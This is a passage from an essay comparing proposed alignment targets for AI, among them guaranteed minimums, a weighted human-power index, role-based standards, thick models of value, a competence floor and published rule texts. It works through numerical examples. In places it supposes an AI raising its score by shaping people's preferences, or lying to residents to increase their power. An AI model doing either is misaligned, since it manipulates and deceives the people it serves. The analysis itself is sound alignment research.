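The simplest combination guarantees everyone a minimum of certain all-purpose means and follows preferences above that level. This prevents some of the worst results of aggregation. If the minimum includes freedom of worship, a hostile majority can't ban a minority's religion. If it includes access to training, Mira can still take a course even though she has stopped wanting one. Many decisions won't bring anyone close to the minimum, and for those the designers don't need weights that suit everybody.

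When a decision comes near the minimum, the AI's choice can depend on where the minimum is set. Ann and Ben both preferred policy X to policy Y, but X left Ben with only 1 unit of money, while Y gave each of them at least 2 units of both goods. An AI that guarantees everyone one unit of each good will follow their preferences and choose X. An AI that guarantees two units has to choose Y, even though they both prefer X, because X leaves Ben short of money. A minimum makes conflicts with unanimous preferences rarer but doesn't remove them.

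Designers can soften this by guaranteeing people the option to have a resource instead of the resource itself. Ben must then be able to get two units of money, but he may turn them down for more free time. This works for decisions about his own life that he can reverse. It works less well if he gives up the money for good, because he then gives up the option too.

Heitzig and Potham sketch a version based on human power. Their AI would help the person it works for, perhaps through an assistance game, but would take an action only if it expected aggregate human power over time to be at least as high as if today's level continued forever. They warn that there might be no action that satisfies such a constraint. In a deep recession, for example, people's power might fall whatever the AI did, and the AI would need another rule for choosing the least bad action.

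Their constraint also protects only aggregate power, which is weaker than protecting each person's power. Suppose Dina has 2 bits of power and Ben has 4, so that aggregate power is 1.68 when ξ (the parameter that protects the least powerful) is 1. Ben's assistant could permanently take 0.1 bits from Dina as long as it gave Ben at least 0.49. A minimum of 2 bits for each person would forbid this. Because the constraint uses today's level as its baseline, it also gives the assistant no reason to increase Dina's power if she has very little now.

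A guaranteed minimum inherits problems from both targets. Somebody has to decide what it includes and which shortfall to fix first when the AI can't fix them all. Above the minimum, the AI still has to learn people's preferences and combine them, and it can still raise its score by changing them.

### Shifting weight between goals

Heitzig and Potham also suggest a middle ground between their index and assistance games. The AI would start out treating all of a person's possible goals alike, then give more weight to the ones she seems to have. In their power formula, this means putting a weight w on each goal:

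weighted power = log2 of the sum, over all possible goals, of w × C^ζ

Here C is her chance of attaining the goal, and ζ sets how much reliability matters. Each goal's weight is the probability the AI assigns to her having that goal, so the weights add up to 1.

Suppose Dina might want to see her friends, go to work or visit the clinic this evening. The AI can send a minibus, which has an 80% chance of getting her to whichever place she wants. Or it can book a taxi that is certain to reach her friends but can't take her anywhere else. The table shows her weighted power in bits when ζ is 2 and delay doesn't matter.

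| Weight on friends, work and clinic | Minibus | Taxi | What the AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 each | −0.64 | −1.58 | Minibus |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | −0.64 | −1.00 | Minibus |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | −0.64 | −0.32 | Taxi |
| 100%, 0, 0 | −0.64 | 0 | Taxi |

The minibus scores 0.94 bits on the unweighted index and the taxi scores 0. Equal weights lower both figures by log2(3), or about 1.58, because the sum over goals equals the average multiplied by the number of goals, as Heitzig and Potham noted in 2025. Subtracting the same amount from every option can't change which is best, so for Dina alone, equal weights lead to the same decisions as the index.

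If all the weight is on seeing her friends, the sum has only one term, and weighted power is ζ × log2(C). The AI then ranks options only by how likely they are to get her to her friends, as an ordinary assistant that knew her goal would.

Evidence moves the AI between these extremes. Suppose Dina is eight times as likely to ask for her friends' address if she wants to see them as if she has either of the other goals. If she asks once, the weight on friends rises from a third to 80%, and the AI switches to the taxi. Heitzig and Potham would also let the AI "unlearn", since people change. If its weights moved halfway back to equal each week, the weight on friends would fall to 57% after a week, and the AI would send the minibus again. Designers decide how closely the AI follows what it has learned about her by setting how fast it learns and unlearns.

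The formula can still go wrong between the extremes. If the weight on friends is 70%, the minibus has an 80% chance of taking Dina where she wants to go and the taxi has a 70% chance. But the AI books the taxi, because squaring the minibus's chances reduces its total to 0.64, which is less than 0.70. An assistant that maximised her chance of getting what she wants would not book the taxi until the weight on friends reached 80%. Setting ζ to 1 would fix this, but Heitzig and Potham's axioms require ζ to be above 1. They chose this because reliable options give a person more power, but that reason is much less persuasive when the AI is guessing which option she wants.

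Weighting goals removes one fault of the index. Without weights, splitting each of Ben's goals into two equally attainable versions would add a bit to his power and so reduce his influence on shared decisions. Now each version gets half the weight, so his power stays the same. But if designers split only his shopping goals and the AI starts with equal weights, shopping will still count for too much.

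Learning preferences causes other faults. Mira never applies for courses, so the AI will gradually give them less weight. Designers could set a minimum weight for every goal, such as 10% for each of Dina's three, but with thousands of goals the minimum would have to be tiny. The AI could also raise its score by persuading Dina to want whatever is easiest to provide, unless it judged the result by her earlier weights. But Dina's complaint that she doesn't want to go to work does change the weights, whereas the unweighted index gave the AI no reason to act on it.

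An AI that gives full weight to a single goal for each person may be unable to rank its options when it serves several people. Suppose Ben's only goal is a law that shortens working hours and Ana's is to prevent it. Whichever way the AI decides, one of them has no chance of success. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so aggregate power is minus infinity either way, and the AI can't rank the two options. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by requiring that every state of the world satisfy at least one of each person's goals. An AI that serves a population would therefore have to keep some weight on goals that people don't appear to have, or combine people's power by a different rule.

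### Standards for a social role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI with standards suited to its social role, rather than with preferences. Everyone with a stake would negotiate and agree on these standards. An AI tutor and an AI traffic controller would follow different standards, and nobody would have to measure their achievements on a common scale.

For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest the ideal of a *good assistant*. Such an assistant would not assume that Ben's choices at work reveal what he wants at home. When his options were hard to compare, it would stay neutral about which was best and help him make an informed decision. It would let his values change without manipulating them. If he wanted to hurt someone out of anger, it might try to dissuade him, and might refuse to help.

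Given Ben's two offers, this assistant would tell him how small his pension will be and let him decide. It would still need to learn his preferences, but the standard would determine how it used them. His means would also matter, since the assistant is supposed to leave him better able to decide.

Their best argument is that developers already do something like this. When annotators judge which response is more helpful or less harmful, they provide evidence about a standard, even though researchers call their judgements preferences. A second, political argument is that no developer has much incentive to build an AI that serves all of humanity impartially, while people with opposed interests can often agree on what a doctor or a driver must not do.

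The main objection is that the ideal doesn't settle hard cases. If Ben wants to spend all his savings on a month with his father, respecting his autonomy conflicts with protecting his future. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society will have to settle such questions collectively. The norms of existing human roles are a useful start, but people developed them for human workers. For instance, anyone may write to their political representative, and this works partly because writing takes time, but an AI assistant could send a million letters without breaking the rule.

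### Richer models of what people value

An assistant can meet the standards of its role and still work for an organisation whose aims harm people. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, including Gabriel and Heitzig, therefore want to align AI systems and institutions together. They describe how a platform measures a person's wish for connection as "daily active users", which the market then translates into quarterly revenue. Each step loses information about what the person wanted.

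One proposed remedy is "thick models of value", which would represent why people want things and how their values fit together. They should distinguish lasting values from cravings and passing fads, represent shared values, and carry over to new situations. For example, a model could record that a man wants free time because his father is ill. If a user asked for help with her health, the AI might learn that she cares more about vitality and joy than about living as long as possible.

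Edelman and colleagues compare such a model to a grammar. A grammar limits what counts as a sentence without telling anyone what to say, and their models would likewise limit what counts as a value without telling people which values to hold. They argue that preference-based methods already rely on hidden judgements about what counts as a value. A researcher could ask someone to make endlessly many comparisons, and to choose those that reveal whether that person values integrity, the researcher must already have some idea of what integrity is. On this view, designers would do better to state their theory of value openly.

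But deciding what counts as a value is less neutral than deciding what counts as a sentence. Edelman and colleagues want to recognise what "most people" would accept as legitimate values, such as love and responsibility. That test is a kind of majority vote, and it could go against someone with an unusual way of life. Someone devoted to collecting rare stamps might say he values it deeply, but the model might classify it as a taste. Richer models also leave open how to combine different people's values. If Ben wants shorter hours for his father's sake and Ana wants longer ones to pay off her debts, an AI with this information has a better chance of finding a compromise, but it still needs a rule for cases where no compromise exists.

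The approach is also at an early stage. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe it as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

### A fixed floor for the AI's conduct

Kazeev and Phan want less emphasis on what people value and more on how well the AI does its job. The AI's objective would be competence, meaning it solves the user's problem, within fixed constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They call competence and these three constraints a floor. An AI that can't help without breaking a constraint should refuse. Within the constraints, the AI could still adapt its language and customs to its users, and take different sides of legitimate disagreements, such as how much family duty should count in career advice.

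Kazeev and Phan compare their floor to Rawls's primary goods, because accuracy, honesty and predictable rules help with almost any goal. The floor is therefore related to an index of all-purpose means, but it is a useful addition because it constrains how the AI behaves, while the index measures what people have. For example, an AI maximising human power might lie to residents about how many neighbours had signed up for an evening bus. The floor would forbid the lie, however much power it would give people.

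The strongest argument for the floor is that testers can check it without asking whether users are pleased. For instance, they can score an AI's forecasts against what happened, or see whether its stated confidence stays the same when they reword a question, and flattering users doesn't improve either result.

However, the floor does not determine what the AI should do for Ben, because the AI can describe both offers accurately, honestly and lawfully. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines how success is measured, and that choosing between contested goals is a legitimate value trade-off. So the AI is back to following Ben's preferences about his own hours, and to combining them with Ana's when the question is a law on working hours.

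The floor may also fail to exclude the practices Kazeev and Phan most oppose. They note that hitting children at home is still lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions. An AI there could accurately report that hitting children harms them and still, if asked, give lawful and honest advice on how to do it. By lawfulness they mean that rules apply predictably to everyone, but a government can apply an unjust law predictably. They reply that separate safety limits on lawful but harmful outputs would remain. Those limits, rather than the floor, would then prevent much of the harm, and someone would have to justify them on other grounds.

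The constraints aren't entirely fixed either. Kazeev and Phan allow an assistant to write a persuasive sales pitch but not to invent a customer's testimonial. They accept that developers will enforce honesty more or less strictly depending partly on what users tolerate. If a law requires the AI to leave something out, they want it to omit as little as possible and disclose the omission where the law allows. If a government requires the AI to assert something false, the developer can only obey or leave the market.

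### Principles from a fair procedure

Gabriel proposes letting people choose principles for AI by a fair process. The main attraction is that people who disagree with the outcome can still have a reason to accept it. If Ben had the same say as everyone else, he can think the principle is mistaken without thinking that a company imposed it on him.

The main objection is still that someone has to define the procedure, and even a single procedure can give different answers. For example, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that Harsanyi thought a person behind the veil of ignorance should treat herself as equally likely to be anyone and choose the best average outcome, while Rawls thought she should choose the outcome that is best for whoever is worst off.

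Of the three policies for Dina and Ben, Harsanyi's reasoning favours the one that gives them 1 and 6 bits of power, and Rawls's favours the one that gives them 2.1 bits each. Designers who appeal to the veil of ignorance therefore still have to decide how cautious the people behind it should be.

### Whether agreement brings aggregation back

To agree on standards, people have to combine their views about them. Suppose a company's employees are deciding whether the AI that assigns shifts should give priority to long service, family duties or output. Majority preferences among these standards can form a cycle, and Arrow's theorem applies to rankings of standards just as it does to rankings of outcomes.

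Requiring everyone to agree avoids the circularity, but it lets anyone who benefits from the present arrangement veto changes to it. For example, long-serving employees who already get the best shifts could refuse every new schedule.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider several less demanding rules. Developers could give copyright holders a veto over an AI that copies their work, even if most users would enjoy having it. They could consult mainly the people a harm would affect, who also tend to know most about it. Where disagreement is severe, they could give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. Each rule still aggregates people's judgements, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would say that aggregation is now only a way to find a good standard and doesn't define what the AI is for, so people can still call the result of a vote mistaken.

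Aggregation is probably easier to defend in this form. People can give each other reasons for a general standard and revise it when they see its effects. A standard can also leave private decisions alone, so Ben's neighbours don't get to vote on how he spends his savings.

Kazeev and Phan object that a negotiation among people with harmful values may endorse those values. If 60% of a population wanted an AI to serve the other 40% badly, the majority could adopt that as the standard. To prevent this, designers would have to set some limits before the negotiation. They could publish those limits with their reasons and let people challenge them, as Kazeev and Phan recommend for their floor. But the limits' authority would not come from the agreement, since they determine what people may agree to.

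### Rules that developers publish

AI companies already write down standards for their systems. Edelman and colleagues class Anthropic's constitutional AI and OpenAI's Model Spec as "values-as-text", because both express values in ordinary language that the AI must interpret. In constitutional AI, a model criticises its own answers, revises them, and trains on the revisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues welcome the method as a step towards aligning AI to principles of good assistance.

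Rules in ordinary language can appeal to preferences, autonomy, access to means, or none of these. The examples below are illustrations, not quotations from either company.

| Possible rule | What it appeals to | What the AI does about Ben's offers |
|---|---|---|
| Do what the user asks | Stated preferences | Accepts the time offer for him |
| Do what he would want if he knew the facts | Informed preferences | Tells him about his pension and may recommend the money offer |
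| Leave decisions about his own life to him | Autonomy | Explains both offers and waits |
| Keep his future options open | Access to means | Steers him towards the money offer |
| Never tell him anything false | None of these | Doesn't exaggerate how small his pension will be |

A developer could reasonably include all five rules, but the first and fourth conflict in Ben's case, so the AI's behaviour depends on which takes priority or how it weighs them. If the developer leaves this to the AI's judgement, its training will determine part of the choice between preferences and means.

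Edelman and colleagues think such texts are too loose. They give examples of AI moderators that ban minorities for reclaiming slurs, systems that are swayed by political slogans, and developers who keep patching vague principles that fail in new situations. These examples don't show how common such failures are. One advantage of written rules over a reward model or a list of millions of possible goals is that Ben can read them. He can point to a rule and argue that the AI broke it, or that the rule is wrong. But to predict what the AI will do when two rules conflict, he would also need to see how it has decided similar cases.
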